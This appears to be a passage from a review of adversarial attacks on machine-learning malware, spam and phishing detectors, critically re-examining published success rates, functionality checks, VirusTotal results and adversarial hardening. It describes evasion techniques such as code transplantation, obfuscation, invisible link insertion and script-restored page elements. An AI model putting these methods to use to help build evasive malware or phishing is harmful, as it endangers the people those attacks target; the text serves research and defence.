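The simplest method is to add content the program never uses. Software can insert data copied from a harmless program into a Windows file, or add unneeded permissions to an Android app's manifest. Static features count this content whether or not it does anything, so the feature vector looks more like a harmless program's. The original instructions don't change, so the risk of breaking the malware is fairly low.

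In a transplantation attack, software finds a component in a harmless app, collects everything the component depends on, and copies it all into the malware in a place where it never runs. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked Android detectors this way. The drawback is that the copied code brings in many unintended features. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on the Drebin detector. It was meant to change an average of 5.0 features per app but changed 20.7, because it didn't account for the features that came in with the dependencies. Across both detectors they tested, the average app grew by 24%.

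Obfuscation hides what is already in an app. Software can encrypt the app's web addresses, rename its components, or call an Android function indirectly so that a static scan doesn't find the call. Packing is an extreme form of obfuscation. Obfuscation removes suspicious features, whereas adding content can only outweigh them. It is also riskier, because the app crashes if other code still refers to a renamed component by its old name.

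These methods target static features. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) attacks detectors that use a dynamic feature, the sequence of requests a program makes to Windows as it runs. Its software leaves the malware's own requests in place and inserts harmless ones between them.

### How software chooses the changes

An app may offer thousands of possible alterations, so the software needs a way to search through them. With white-box access it can use gradients, which measure how much the detector's score responds to each feature. But a gradient describes features, and the software has to alter a program. Scano and colleagues connect the two with a table of effects, E, which has a row for each feature and a column for each alteration. An entry is 1 if the alteration adds the feature, −1 if it hides the feature, and 0 otherwise. If t lists which alterations the attacker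 makes, the new feature vector is

x′ = x + Et,

with any value above 1 cut back to 1. For a detector that adds up weights w, the entries of wᵀE give the effect of each alteration on the score, side effects included.

Suppose a detector adds 1.0 to an app's score for a suspicious function call, adds 1.0 for an indirect call, and subtracts 0.5 for a common advertising library. A malicious app that makes the suspicious call directly scores 1.0. Hiding the call removes that point but adds another, because the hidden call is indirect, so the score stays at 1.0. Adding the library lowers the score to 0.5. An attacker whose search ignores side effects would hide the call instead, because the search would count only the point removed.

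Pierazzi and colleagues thought such side effects were generally infeasible to compute in advance for programs. Scano and colleagues computed them in advance for Drebin's features by simple text matching, partly because each of their alterations is so small. They evaded Drebin by changing an average of 1.0 features, and SecSVM, a version of Drebin designed to resist attacks, by changing an average of 6.2.

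Software can use a genetic algorithm when it has no access to the detector's workings. The algorithm tries several sets of alterations, keeps those that lower the detector's score most, and combines or randomly modifies them to produce the next sets. Scano and colleagues' software, DroidBreaker, first uses six queries to find out which kinds of alteration affect the score. This cut the average number of candidates from 14,418 to 3,080 in one test. The method counts as black-box, but it needs a numerical score, which many real products don't reveal.

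In a reinforcement learning attack, software called an agent trains on many programs. It alters one program after another and receives a reward whenever an altered program evades the detector. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next alteration, which it can apply to malware it has never seen. In *REPLICANT*, the agent also decides when to query the target detector, which returns only a label. The agent trains beforehand on a surrogate, a detector the attacker built as a substitute for the target.

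The changes an attacker can make to a file may matter more than the attacker's knowledge of the detector. Rullo ran 11 standard attacks against MalConv, using 285 Windows programs. The best white-box attack found at least one evasive version for 56% of the programs. The best black-box attack, which inserts content from harmless files, did so for 96.5%, and the worst black-box attack for only 1%. The comparison between the two types isn't quite fair, because the black-box attacks were allowed 80 rounds and the white-box attacks 15. But knowledge can't explain the differences among the black-box attacks, since they all had the same access. Rullo ran the attacks to produce training data and didn't check whether the altered files worked.

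### Does the altered malware still work?

Many researchers have relied on a smoke test, which checks only that software can rebuild the altered app and install it. Some also open the app to see whether it crashes. Malicious code often runs in the background with no visible sign, so an app can pass both checks even if that code no longer works.

Scano and colleagues compare execution traces instead. Their software runs the original and the altered app on a real phone, since some malware behaves differently when it detects a simulated one. The software works through the buttons and menus of each app in the same order for four minutes and records calls to security-related Android functions. The altered app passes if it doesn't crash, doesn't run the inserted calls, and calls every function that the original called.

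They applied all three levels of testing to their own attack and to three earlier ones:

| Attack | Installed | Ran without crashing | Kept its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE (2020) | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
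| AdvDroidZero (2023) | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The original code from Pierazzi and colleagues built only 4 of 100 apps in the attack on Drebin and none in the attack on SecSVM. Scano and colleagues repaired a fault that kept the software from inserting code. Every app then installed and evaded the detector, but all of those they tried to run failed at start-up. A study that checked only installation and evasion would have reported a 100% success rate for malware that can't run. A second repair removed faulty copies of Android's own code, and then all 50 apps ran. Scano and colleagues report in their table that 32 of these apps kept their behaviour, but give the number as 38 in the text.

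These results come from researchers comparing their own method, DroidBreaker, with its rivals, so they had an incentive to make DroidBreaker work well. They repaired the transplantation code twice but didn't repair ADE, which they judged to need a substantial rewrite. ADE couldn't build any apps from their data, so they tested apps that its makers had released, and its 8 out of 50 therefore comes from different malware. Some of the failures may also be due to age, because the transplantation code depends heavily on particular versions of Android's development tools and the test phone ran a version of Android newer than the attack. The failures in 2026 show that anyone who reuses the code now and checks only whether the apps install will get the wrong answer, but they don't prove that the apps Pierazzi and colleagues built in 2019 were broken.

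The trace comparison can fail an app that works, because malware may behave differently from one run to the next. Such variation probably accounts for few of the 18 failures after the second repair, though, since 46 of DroidBreaker's 50 apps passed the same test. Of the four that failed, two also broke when the researchers took them apart and rebuilt them unchanged, and the recording tool couldn't fully trace the calls of the other two. The test can also pass an app that doesn't work, because the list of functions looks the same if the altered malware calls the right functions but sends the wrong data.

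DroidBreaker also isn't designed to meet two of Pierazzi and colleagues' four feasibility conditions, plausibility and robustness to clean-up. Scano and colleagues defend leaving out plausibility on the grounds that the attacker has to fool a detector, and that nobody has tested with human analysts whether transplanted code looks any more natural. That seems right for malware that no one will inspect. DroidBreaker also adds permissions the app doesn't need, which a clean-up step might remove. Pierazzi and colleagues criticised an older attack for the same weakness. Scano and colleagues answer that no machine-learning malware detector actually does this kind of clean-up and that doing it reliably is hard. Their attack is therefore realistic against the detectors researchers use today, but a defender who added a clean-up step might stop part of it.

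### Success rate times functional rate

In black-box tests on an older set of apps, with at most 40 queries each, DroidBreaker got 94% of malicious apps past Drebin and AdvDroidZero got 84% past it. The two attacks look similar until one allows for broken apps:

- DroidBreaker: 0.94 × 0.92 = 86%
- AdvDroidZero: 0.84 × 0.56 = 47%

(The paper prints 48% for AdvDroidZero.) The gap has widened from 10 percentage points to 39. On newer apps, AdvDroidZero's rate against Drebin was only 31% before the correction and about 17% after it.

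Multiplying the evasion rate by the functional rate assumes that apps that evade the detector are as likely to work as the others, unless the researchers measured the functional rate only on apps that evaded. If 84 of 100 apps evade and 56 work, anywhere from 40 to 56 could do both. The true figure may well be at the lower end, because a heavily altered app is more likely both to evade the detector and to break. The safest method is to test each app for evasion and function and count those that pass both tests.

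AdvDroidZero's functional rate of 56% may also be too high. Only 66 of 100 altered apps installed, but 42 of the 50 in the next test ran without crashing, so those 50 probably came from the apps that had installed. If so, only 0.66 × 0.56 = 37% of all the altered apps worked, and the corrected success rate against Drebin could be as low as 31%.

*REPLICANT* makes no such correction. Its attacker also transplants code from harmless apps, but the researchers calculated beforehand how each transplant would change the features and ran the attack on the feature vectors. They assume that each resulting app could be built and would work. In Scano and colleagues' test, the repaired transplantation code broke 36% of apps (24% if the paper's text is right), and its side effects were four times as large as planned. *REPLICANT* draws on a later version of that code, which may be better. Until someone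 builds and runs the apps, its success rates are best read as upper estimates.

### Which programs count

Košťál and Jureček report that 98.35% of their altered Windows programs evaded a detector trained on EMBER2018. They started with 44,607 malicious files sorted by family, and the detector caught 18,750 of them (about 42%) before they were altered. The 98.35% is the share of those 18,750 files whose altered versions evaded the detector, which was 18,441 files.

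That is a fair way to calculate a success rate, but it doesn't show how much the attack adds. The detector missed 57.9% of the files before anyone altered them and 92.5% afterwards. More than half of the 41,037 altered files it missed came from originals it had also missed. In 3,001 cases, the detector flagged the altered file but not the original.

The 98.35% also combines the results of five attack programs, which Košťál and Jureček ran in six configurations. For each file, they usually kept the version with the lowest score from the detector, then used the same detector to measure the result. An attacker could do the same only with unlimited access to the detector's scores. On another collection, sorted by type of malware, the same procedure succeeded on 92.2% of the files that the detector had caught.

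It is also unclear how many of the altered files are still malware. Košťál and Jureček did not test whether the files still worked, and they acknowledge that some may be faulty. While checking their results, they found that one of the attack programs, Pesidious, had returned the same output for different inputs more than 2,400 times and had returned the input unchanged about 500 times. Another had produced files of over a gigabyte. They replaced or removed these files, but such bugs are hard to notice when researchers look only at the detector's verdicts. The dataset is useful for studying what the detector misses, but a researcher who needs working malware would have to test each file first.

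The results depend as much on the detector as on the attack. The EMBER2024 detector caught 97.6% of the same family-sorted originals, and the attack programs had little success against it.

*REPLICANT* has a similar problem with its denominator. Its trained attacker got 78.8% of malicious apps past Android detectors within 20 queries, on average across 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target. The test included only apps that every detector caught. On malware from the year after their training data, the detectors missed an average of 63.8% with no attack at all. If the attack worked equally well on everything a detector caught, the share of malware getting through would rise from 64% to about

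0.638 + 0.362 × 0.788 = 92%.

This is a rough estimate, because apps that every detector catches are probably harder to disguise than the rest, but it shows that ageing alone would let more malware past the detectors than the attack would add. Age also makes the attack easier. Its success rate rose from 70.0% on malware from the same year as the detector's training data to 95.4% on malware from three years later.

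### Malware that changes from run to run

Attackers face an additional difficulty with detectors that watch a program run, because the same malware may make different requests each time, depending on the state of the computer and network and the timing of other processes. An attack designed for one recorded sequence of requests can therefore fail on the next run.

Digregorio and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the altered malware evades the detector when it runs again. To handle variation between runs, they tried running the malware five times and designing the attack around the longest sequence. They also tried searching for insertions that work on all the recorded sequences at once.

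Digregorio and colleagues report a success rate of up to 99% in their abstract. For attacks on real programs, that figure is 72 of 73 runs. Since they ran each altered program five times, the 73 runs represent only about 15 programs. The figure also comes from the narrowest setting, in which the attacker had only a handful of different requests to insert and could lengthen the sequence by at most 5%. When they included programs with any number of available requests, the success rate was 57–60% for the first method and 65–87% for the second. They suggest that the narrow setting is easier because malware with few available requests varies less between runs.

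These were white-box attacks. In the black-box test, the altered malware evaded a different detector in 47% to 63% of runs. At its recommended false positive rate of 0.1%, that detector failed to recognise the original malware, so the researchers made it stricter by lowering its threshold until the false positive rate was between 10% and 32.5%. No company could use a detector that blocks at least one harmless program in ten. The test shows that the attack can work against a detector the attacker hasn't seen, but it gives no usable estimate of how often it would succeed in practice.

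According to Digregorio and colleagues, 89% of the altered malware kept its behaviour. They listed the requests that appeared in all five runs of the original, then checked that each appeared in at least one of the five runs of the altered version. They call 89% a lower bound, because some of the failures may be natural variation. But the test is also lenient, because malware that did its job in every run before the attack and in only one run afterwards would pass.

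### Trained attackers against random ones

If a sophisticated search is worth the trouble, it should beat an attacker who picks alterations at random. The advantage is often small, and sometimes it is negative. Košťál and Jureček describe earlier tests of two reinforcement-learning attackers for Windows malware, Gym-malware and AMG. This table puts their figures beside two other comparisons:

| Attacker | Test | Trained or guided | Random |
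|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-malware | files evading its target detector | 10–24% | about 2 points lower |
| Gym-malware | median scanners flagging a file, out of 65 (54 before the attack) | 26 | 16 |
| AMG | files evading commercial scanners | 2.31% | 11.65% |
| Tree search (2021) | files evading an unseen detector | 8.78% | 5.26% |
| REPLICANT | apps evading Android detectors | 78.8% | 59.4% |

In the second row, a lower number is better for the attacker, so the random attacker won. It also won against commercial scanners in the AMG test. Košťál and Jureček call AMG's random result "comparable", although the rate is five times as high, so the two percentages may not have been calculated in quite the same way. They took the result seriously enough to run AMG in random mode when they built their own dataset.

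A trained attacker learns the weaknesses of the detector it trains on. AMG's trained version evaded that detector 53.84% of the time, but evaded MalConv only 11.41% of the time. Random changes aren't tailored to any detector, so they don't become less effective when the target changes. In the Gym-malware tests, the most consistently effective alteration was packing, which takes little skill to choose. Random changes may also break more programs, and scanners may be less likely to flag a broken file, which would make the random attacker seem more effective than it is.

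Boutsikas, Eren and colleagues (2021) describe the tree search in the table in *Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery*. They treated evasion as a game in which each alteration is a move, and searched for a short winning sequence against a surrogate. The search succeeded for 52% of the malware, but only 8.78% of those successes also got past the real target. They say they focused on altering malware itself, yet EMBER contains only features, so the software changed entries such as the number of sections, under rules meant to keep the changes plausible. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about how well attacks transfer between detectors, but not about whether anyone could build malware with the altered features.

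The comparison in *REPLICANT* is the most carefully designed of these, because the random attacker chose from the same list of transplants as the trained one. The 19-point gap between them therefore comes from the choice of changes and the timing of queries. Two older attacks, AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid, succeeded 61.5% and 56.6% of the time in the same test, about the same as random choice. Both were designed to use the target's scores, but in this test they had to rely on scores from a surrogate, which may have been a poor substitute.

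Training an attack model requires a surrogate detector, a large collection of malware and some expertise, while random alteration requires only a tool and a scanner to check the results. If a criminal can get much of the same benefit from random alteration, an advanced attack should be judged by how much it adds, but most papers report only how often it succeeds.

### Why VirusTotal is not an installed antivirus product

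Researchers often upload altered malware to VirusTotal to show that an attack works on commercial products. This access is realistic because anyone can submit a file. Scano and colleagues allowed themselves ten queries per app and used the number of products that flagged it as the score. The average share of products flagging an app fell from 27% to 13%.

Part of that fall came from signing the apps again. Anyone who changes an Android app has to do this, which changes the app's hash, and products that look for known files may then fail to recognise it. When Scano and colleagues signed the original apps again and changed nothing else, the share fell to 22%. Without this control, the whole fall would have looked like evasion of machine learning. For one family, Joker, new signatures alone reduced detections from 23 to 14, and the full attack reduced them to 8.

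A lower average also doesn't make the malware safe from detection. At 13%, about nine of the 70 products still flagged a typical altered app, which is enough for it to count as malware under EMBER2024's rule of five detections. The average is the wrong measure for an attacker anyway, because a victim normally has one product. A drop from 19 detections to 9 helps the attacker only if the victim's product is among the ten that changed their verdict. Scano and colleagues report that some major products, including Avast's mobile scanner, missed most of the altered apps. Košťál and Jureček looked separately at ten products that had done well in independent tests and found most of them fairly resistant to the altered Windows files. The products easiest to fool were elsewhere on the list of 70.

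The version of a product on VirusTotal may also differ from the one that customers install. Košťál and Jureček point out that it may run with different settings, for example without the cloud service that runs a suspicious file and monitors what it does. An attack that changes only static features could therefore evade detection on VirusTotal but be caught on a customer's computer when the malware starts to act. VirusTotal may also detect attacks that would succeed on customers' computers, if a company uses stricter settings on VirusTotal than it would risk on those computers, where false alarms do more harm.

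Timing adds to the uncertainty, since products can start to detect a file weeks after they first missed it. Evading detection for a day may be enough for a criminal who sends everything out that day, but not for one who wants to stay on a computer for months.

A more realistic test is to install a product in a virtual machine and attack it there. MAB-Malware, one of the programs Košťál and Jureček used, can do this. Results on individual products vary widely. According to Košťál and Jureček, the developers of another program, MalwareTotal, reported evasion rates of 92.63% and 98.52% on two commercial products, compared with 17.33% and 14.93% for an older attack. To count as a realistic success, the altered malware would also have to run on the protected machine and finish its work before the product stopped it.

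## Laboratory attacks on spam and phishing filters

An altered spam or phishing message works only if the recipient still understands the offer or believes that the message comes from a bank. The only direct way to test this is to show the message to people, whereas software can at least partly test whether altered malware runs. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that researchers mostly use automatic measures instead, because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect.

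### Five ways to alter a message or page

| Change | What should stay the same | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Add harmless words | the whole original message | none, since the original wording is still there |
| Misspell words or use look-alike characters | what a person reads | number of characters changed |
| Replace words with synonyms | the meaning and usually the grammar | similarity score, grammar checker |
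| Rewrite the whole message | the offer or request | similarity score, human readers |
| Change a web page's code | how the page looks and works | the design of each change |

All of these checks can give wrong results. Adding words, as in Lowd and Meek's good-word attack, leaves the offer intact, but a paragraph of unrelated words may put the reader off. For misspellings, researchers often use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Changing "free" to "fee" reverses the offer with a distance of only 1, while "f r e e" is still easy to read at a distance of 3.

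To check synonyms, software turns each word or sentence into a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. It then computes the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if they point the same way. The attack accepts a substitute only if the cosine is above a chosen threshold. This check can fail too. If an attack on a classifier of film reviews replaces "riveting" with "baffling" and the verdict changes from positive to negative, the classifier may be right and the similarity score wrong. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) makes this point about attacks that preserve meaning only according to a second model.

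### What happens when the checks are stricter

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, list four requirements that an altered text may have to meet, depending on the attacker's situation. It should keep its meaning, contain no new grammatical errors, overlap with the original to a stated degree, and not make a reader suspect tampering.

Morris and colleagues examined two well-known attacks that swap words for synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Human judges rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both well below the 4 they consider necessary. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. In one film review, "Great character interaction"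 became "Gargantuan character interaction".

Morris and colleagues then added the grammar checker to TextFooler and raised its similarity thresholds until judges agreed, on average, that the altered text kept its meaning. On five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Removing the grammar checker raised the rate by at most two percentage points, while removing the threshold for similar words raised it to 53–87%.

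Loose checks had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack. When both had to pass the same strict checks on short film reviews, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6%), but it needed about 4,400 queries per text, compared with 27 for TextFooler's.

None of the five datasets contains spam. A small change of meaning can change the correct label of a film review, so an attack that changes the meaning may not have fooled the classifier. But a message that offers a "complimentary award" instead of a "free prize" is still spam, so a spammer can use much looser synonyms than Morris and colleagues allow, as long as people still want the award. The drop to 5–15% therefore probably overstates how much a spammer would lose by writing messages that make sense.

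### The case for visible damage

According to an early survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), attacks that use misspellings or broken grammar are acceptable only for adversarial hardening, because people and grammar checkers easily notice the errors.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) disagree in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They argue that an attacker wants to get past the filter and get the message across, and doesn't care how many changes that takes. They would judge an attack first by its success rate, whether the harmful content survives, and how few queries it needs. They concede that fluent spam gets more of the responses a spammer wants, but rank fluency below the other aims when they conflict.

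Their own attack, ROCKET, adds words that are common in legitimate messages and then makes random misspellings until the verdict changes. It sees only the verdict, never a score. They took its rules from real users' attempts to evade filters, practitioners' experience, research papers, reports on contests and their own intuition. They compared it with five published attacks on a filter built from BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification:

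| Attack | Type of change | SpamAssassin: success | Queries | Enron-Spam: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | synonyms | 0.2% | 962 | 0.1% | 682 |
| PWWS | synonyms | 0.3% | 1,309 | 0.0% | 929 |
| SememePSO | related words | 0.9% | 1,946 | 1.0% | 1,725 |
| BERT-Attack | words suggested by a model | 2.2% | 4,336 | 1.4% | 2,955 |
| DeepWordBug | misspellings | up to 0.1% | 264 | 0.0% | 182 |
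| ROCKET | added words and misspellings | 1.1% | 60 | 6.5% | 57 |

ROCKET needs far fewer queries than the other attacks in the table, but all of them fail most of the time. ROCKET did better on offensive posts, where it succeeded 64% to 72% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures in the table to the lack of scores and to the distinctive features of tasks like spam detection, on which the filter was more than 99% accurate.

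Source leakage may be part of the explanation. A filter that has learned to recognise the mail of a few Enron employees will keep blocking a spam message after "free" becomes "fr3e", because the message still doesn't look like Enron mail. Adding words copied from legitimate mail could make it look more like Enron mail, which would fit ROCKET's better result on Enron-Spam. If this is right, the low success rates partly reflect how the corpora were assembled, and a filter trained on more varied mail could be easier to evade.

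It is also unclear whether spam altered by ROCKET would still sell anything, because human judges rated only altered fake reviews and offensive posts. On a scale from 0 to 2 for how well the texts kept their harmful content, ROCKET scored 1.78 for fake reviews and 1.98 for offensive posts. BERT-Attack, the most successful of the older attacks on spam, scored 0.45 and 0.35, so many of its successes on those two tasks had destroyed the message.

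Chen and colleagues claim that ordinary people write these attacks by hand, with no knowledge of language processing. *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2022) assumes instead that many attackers will use whatever is most convenient, such as published attack software. If they do, TextFooler is a realistic attack, even though its synonyms can be odd.

Researchers can also find realistic misspellings by collecting ones that people have used. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le and colleagues (2022) built attacks from misspellings that people had written online, whereas randomly swapping letters can produce spellings that nobody has used. But people who disguise insults to get them past moderators may misspell words differently from spammers.

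Both sides of the dispute can be right, because some readers tolerate alterations more than others. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegally shared PDF even though they know someone has altered it. Readers looking for cheap pills may be just as tolerant of odd spelling, but those about to type in a bank password may not be.

### How suspicious altered text looks

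Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, had people rate sentences from film reviews on a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). They collected 3,715 ratings in the main survey:

| Text | Average rating | Ratings of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% |
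| GeneticAttack (synonyms) | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 2.24 | 21% |
| Random misspellings | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE (words suggested by a model) | 2.68 | 35% |

The difference between raters' judgments of the synonym attacks and of the originals was not quite statistically significant. Misspellings looked more suspicious, though most raters still thought a human had written them. Raters often disagreed, and of the 315 sentences that three people rated, only 43 got the same rating from all three.

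Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, got a much worse result for attackers. Tonni and colleagues report that participants in that study judged 60.33% of altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of originals. Part of the difference arises because Dyrmishi and colleagues offered only two answers, whereas Tonni and colleagues used a scale that lets people express mild doubt. If every rating above 1 on that scale counts as suspicion, 71% of the altered texts were suspicious, but so were 61% of the originals. The studies also rank the attacks differently, with TextFooler looking more suspicious than BAE in the earlier one.

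Asking readers whether a computer altered a message is not quite the right test for spam and phishing, because a reader who thinks a careless criminal typed it by hand will rate computer alteration as unlikely but still delete the message.

### Rewriting by language models

A rewrite can avoid the filter's words without visibly damaging the message. The toy filter adds to a message's score for "free" and "winner". "Your name was drawn, and the prize costs nothing" contains neither word, so it scores −1.0 and passes.

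Researchers used software to paraphrase texts well before chatbots became common. Tonni and colleagues describe one attack that could turn a social media post into biblical prose, a style unlikely to suit a fake product review. In 2022, Chen and colleagues thought paraphrase attacks were unlikely in practice because they require a paraphrasing model. That objection was reasonable at the time, but anyone with a chatbot now has access to such a model.

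The checks also have to change, because character counts are useless when a good rewrite may share few words with the original. A similarity score may stay high even if the rewrite has dropped the link or softened the demand for a password, and without those the attacker earns nothing. A better check would list what the message must keep and look for each item.

Testing a filter only on AI-written messages doesn't measure the effect of rewriting. The classifier mentioned earlier did well on AI-written phishing emails, but it might have done better or worse on human versions of the same emails. To measure the effect, researchers need to compare the filter's results on each original email with its results on the rewrites. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* makes this comparison possible by providing six AI-written variants of each real email.

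### Changes to a page's code

Attackers can change parts of a phishing page's code without changing what visitors see, because a browser displays only part of what the code contains. Emails mostly don't allow this. Many detectors compute their features from the page's code, such as the share of links that lead to other sites or whether the page's title matches its address.

*SpacePhish*, a study by Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan from 2022, tested such detectors with attacks on the feature vector and on the page itself. Two of its attacks add invisible links to the page. One adds a fixed number and requires no knowledge of the detector. The other uses the threshold of one particular feature and adds just enough links to reach it. Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), in *Raze to the Ground*, reran both and added a stronger attack of their own. They used 100 phishing pages, chosen from those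 that the best detector caught. These are the shares of pages that each detector flagged, at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Detector | Features | No attack | Fixed number of links | Just enough links | Montaruli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | code | 81% | 33% | 78% | 0% |
| Neural network | code and address | 94% | 93% | 90% | 0% |
| Random forest | code | 95% | 90% | 79% | 0% |
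| Random forest | code and address | 97% | 96% | 90% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | code | 72% | 51% | 53% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | code and address | 86% | 77% | 72% | 0% |

The attack with inside knowledge did much worse against the first detector than the attack without it, probably because it stops as soon as it has changed its one target feature. The other attack keeps adding links, which also changes several other features, and in this case those extra changes helped the attacker.

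Montaruli and colleagues' attack uses 16 kinds of change, two of them from *SpacePhish*. Eleven need to be made only once. The software tries these one at a time and keeps each one that lowers the detector's score. The other five can be repeated, so it tries all five in each of five rounds and keeps the best one if it lowers the score. The total is 11 + 5 × 5 = 36 queries, and about 30 were enough to reduce detection to zero.

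The detection rates of zero come from only 100 pages, so the true rates could be as high as about 3%. Montaruli and colleagues call the attack black-box, but they designed the changes to defeat the same published list of code features that these detectors use. A phisher could read that list too, but wouldn't know whether a commercial product follows it. The attack also needs a score from the detector after every query. Montaruli and colleagues leave tests on commercial detectors to future work.

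They argue that the changes are feasible because, given how browsers work, each one preserves the page's look and function. This argument is more convincing than a similarity score for text, although comparing screenshots would have been a useful check. Several changes remove a suspicious element from the code and use a script to restore it when the page loads. A detector that loads the page before computing its features might therefore still find the original element.

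### Getting past the filter and then the reader

A phishing page succeeds only if it evades the detector and then deceives a user. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested both steps. They trained a detector on code features, using 15,000 phishing and 15,000 legitimate pages. It caught 98% of phishing pages at a false positive rate of 4%. They then altered phishing pages in four visible ways and kept versions that evaded the detector. They also used real phishing pages that had evaded a company's commercial detector.

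In one study, 470 people in the United States each viewed screenshots of 15 pages that belonged to or imitated 15 well-known brands. Everyone saw seven legitimate pages. Half the participants also saw eight ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw four pages altered in the laboratory and four real evasive ones.

| Phishing pages | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Altered: typos added | 85% |
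| Altered: images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |
| Real pages that evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

In Yuan and colleagues' statistical model, typos multiplied the odds that a participant would judge a page correctly by about 5.6. The other three laboratory changes made no significant difference. One of them replaced the whole background, which changes the picture much more than a few wrong letters do, but participants rarely noticed it. Three of the 89 classifiable comments on those pages mentioned the new background, while 69 of 93 comments on the pages with typos mentioned the typos.

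These figures help with the dispute over visible damage. What matters to a phisher is

chance of success = chance of passing the filter × chance that the reader believes the page.

Yuan and colleagues' detector misses about 2% of ordinary phishing pages, and ordinary pages fooled 49% of participants, so such a page has about a 1% chance of both getting past the detector and fooling a user. Pages with typos fooled only 15% of participants, but typos would still be worth adding even if they got only 7% of pages past the detector. Against a weak filter that catches half of ordinary pages, an ordinary page has about a 25% chance of success, compared with 15% for a page with typos that always gets through. On these numbers, typos can help the attacker only if the filter catches more than about 69% of ordinary pages. Chen and colleagues' tolerance of visible damage therefore makes most sense against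 good filters.

This is only a rough calculation. The researchers told participants the study was about phishing, so people probably recognised more pages than they would have in daily life. Participants also couldn't click on anything or see the page's address. The group that saw typos may have become more suspicious of everything else.

The 63% for real evasive pages is harder to interpret because nobody has the versions these phishers would have made without a detector to evade. The pages may look worse because of the evasion or because the phishers were careless. The pages also imitated only eight of the 15 brands.

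Montaruli and colleagues alter a phishing page's code without changing how the page looks, so the altered page should fool as many people as the original. About half of Yuan and colleagues' participants would presumably still have believed it.

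## Can unrealistic attacks stand in for realistic ones?

Engineers also train detectors on simulated attacks, which is called adversarial hardening. This can take thousands of examples, and attacks that have to produce working programs are slow. Feature-space attacks are usually much faster but often produce feature vectors that no real file could have. If training on such vectors also protected a detector from real altered files, engineers could skip most of the slow attacks, and the many published attacks that are infeasible would still be useful in practice.

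### The cost of realistic examples

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed attacks on text, network traffic and Windows malware. The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the fastest unrealistic attack on the same kind of data. The gap was smallest for text, where the synonym attack PWWS took 0.57 seconds and the misspelling attack DeepWordBug 0.15 seconds. It was largest for malware, where AIMED took 45.3 seconds and a feature-space attack 0.002 seconds. AIMED mutates a Windows program and runs the results in a sealed test environment to check that they still work. At those speeds, attacking EMBER's 300,000 malicious training files on one machine would take about 157 days with AIMED and ten minutes with the feature-space attack.

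Realism is only one reason for the gap. MoEvA2, another feature-space attack in the same comparison, took 36 seconds per example because it also relies on a slow genetic search. The total time also depends on how many files need to be altered. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, hardening a detector on real altered programs took about 0.8 hours per monthly update, similar to the 0.7 to 1.1 hours for feature-space attacks. The researchers kept the time down by altering only the recent malware used for each update and running 30 copies of the attack in parallel. When they altered the older training malware too, the time rose to 18.4 hours and the detector became worse at catching unaltered malware.

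### Classifiers hardened both ways

For each kind of data, Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened one copy of a classifier on unrealistic examples and another on the same number of realistic ones. They then ran a realistic attack on both copies and measured robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that a classifier still gets right.

The text classifiers sorted film reviews, tweets and news stories. The unrealistic attack misspelled words, and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced them with synonyms. The traffic classifiers looked for botnets, or networks of hijacked computers. The unrealistic attack on them was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts a feature vector in the direction that most misleads the classifier. The realistic one, FENCE, also follows gradients but keeps related features, such as the number of packets and bytes, consistent with each other. For Windows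 malware, PGD was again one of the unrealistic attacks, and AIMED was the realistic one.

| Data | Attack in the test | Robust accuracy, no hardening | Hardened on unrealistic examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| News stories | PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |
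| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
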